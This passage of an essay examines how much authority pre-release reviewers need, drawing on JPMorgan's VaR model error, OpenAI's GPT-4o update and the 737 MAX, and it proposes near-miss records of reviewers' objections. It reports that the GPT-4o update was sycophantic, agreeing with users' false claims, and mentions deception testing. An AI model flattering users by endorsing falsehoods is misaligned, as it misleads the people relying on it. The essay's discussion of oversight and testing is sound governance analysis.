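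However, finding the error might not have prevented the loss. The corrected model would have shown roughly twice as much risk, but someone would still have had to make the traders reduce their positions. VaR also describes a single bad day, so even a correct figure would not have warned anyone to expect a loss of $6 billion. JPMorgan therefore needed the knowledge to reject the model, and its risk managers needed the authority to limit the damage using their own judgment.

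A tester who specialised in sycophancy could probably have turned a vague feeling about GPT-4o into a measurement. Suppose the tester wrote 200 prompts in which a user confidently says something false, and gave them to both the old and new versions of the model. If the old version agreed 20% of the time and the new one 35%, the difference would be more than three times its standard error, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The test might have taken a day or two.

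The specialist would have had no more power than before and could still have lost the argument. OpenAI already tested for deception, a similar kind of misbehaviour, but did not generally let those tests block a launch. Still, executives would have found a 15-point increase harder to dismiss than a feeling.

Testers with the same expertise and a veto might have stopped the update, but only if they had been willing to use the veto. Few people would cancel the launch of a model that feels slightly off if users seem to like it. These testers might have been much more willing to hold the update until Monday while somebody wrote the 200 prompts. They probably needed a right to delay the release more than they needed a veto or better training.

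The 737 MAX is the strongest evidence that a veto is not enough. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it approved the plane without knowing crucial facts about MCAS. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority fits this case well, because the FAA had the right to decide while Boeing controlled much of what the FAA knew.

More expertise would not have solved the problem by itself either, because an expert cannot assess a feature that nobody has mentioned. A very good one might have known to ask what the software could do at its most extreme and whether this had changed since the last review. Boeing would then have had to answer or openly mislead the regulator. But if the expert's managers could still overrule an objection when Boeing complained, a good question might have achieved nothing. The people reviewing MCAS needed both the facts and protection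 from Boeing's influence.

Testers may say that something seems "slightly off" about many updates that turn out fine. Their comment about GPT-4o sounds like a warning that OpenAI ignored now that people know the model was sycophantic. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. If testers had felt uneasy about four of them, their unease about this one would have been weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI has not published how often testers raised such concerns.

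### The challenges nobody hears about

These three cases may make weak authority look more common than it is, because the public hears about a review mainly when it fails. If a validator at another bank found a similar formula error in 2012, the developer probably corrected it the same day and nobody wrote a report. Investigators also tend to study the largest failures, where they have good reasons to look for concealment and executives who would not listen.

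Counting more failures would not solve this, because researchers also need to know about the flawed systems that reviewers stopped, and companies rarely publish those cases. Suppose researchers find 20 failed reviews in which the reviewers had a veto and ten in which they did not. Those counts could make vetoes look harmful even if reviewers with a veto had let through only 10% of the flawed systems they examined (20 of 200) and the others had let through 50% (10 of 20).

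Successful challenges occasionally become public. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, it did what it had promised after the GPT-4o update. But the company was already under intense public scrutiny, and without that scrutiny the delay might never have made the news.

Companies could keep records of near misses, meaning flaws that reviewers caught before release or that got through without causing serious harm. For each objection, the record would state what the reviewer had seen, what evidence they asked for, how the developers replied, and whether the company changed or delayed the release. The records should also include objections that turned out to be wrong. The reviewer's reasons should be written down before the outcome is known, because people tend to remember having been more certain than they were.

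Suppose a laboratory's records contain 60 serious objections from one year. It acted on 35 and overruled 25, and five of the 25 later proved right. If the reviewers who raised those five had clear evidence that executives ignored, the laboratory should give reviewers more power. If they had only suspicions they could not support, it should give them more time, better access or help from an expert. A veto, however, might have turned each of the 20 rightly overruled objections into a needless delay.

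The records would be most informative if several laboratories used the same categories and gave their records to a trusted outsider to compare. Each laboratory would probably be reluctant, because a written objection that the company overruled could become evidence in a lawsuit. Some managers will prefer to settle objections in conversation for the same reason. A company could discourage this by requiring a written answer to every serious objection before release, so that a missing record would itself break the company's rules.

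Even complete records may not show whether the reviewer was right when a company stops a release. The company could sometimes find out by continuing to test the rejected version privately, for example by running the sycophancy prompts on an update it had decided not to launch. The records would also omit flaws that no reviewer noticed and that have not yet caused harm. To estimate how many there are, a company would have to plant errors of its own.
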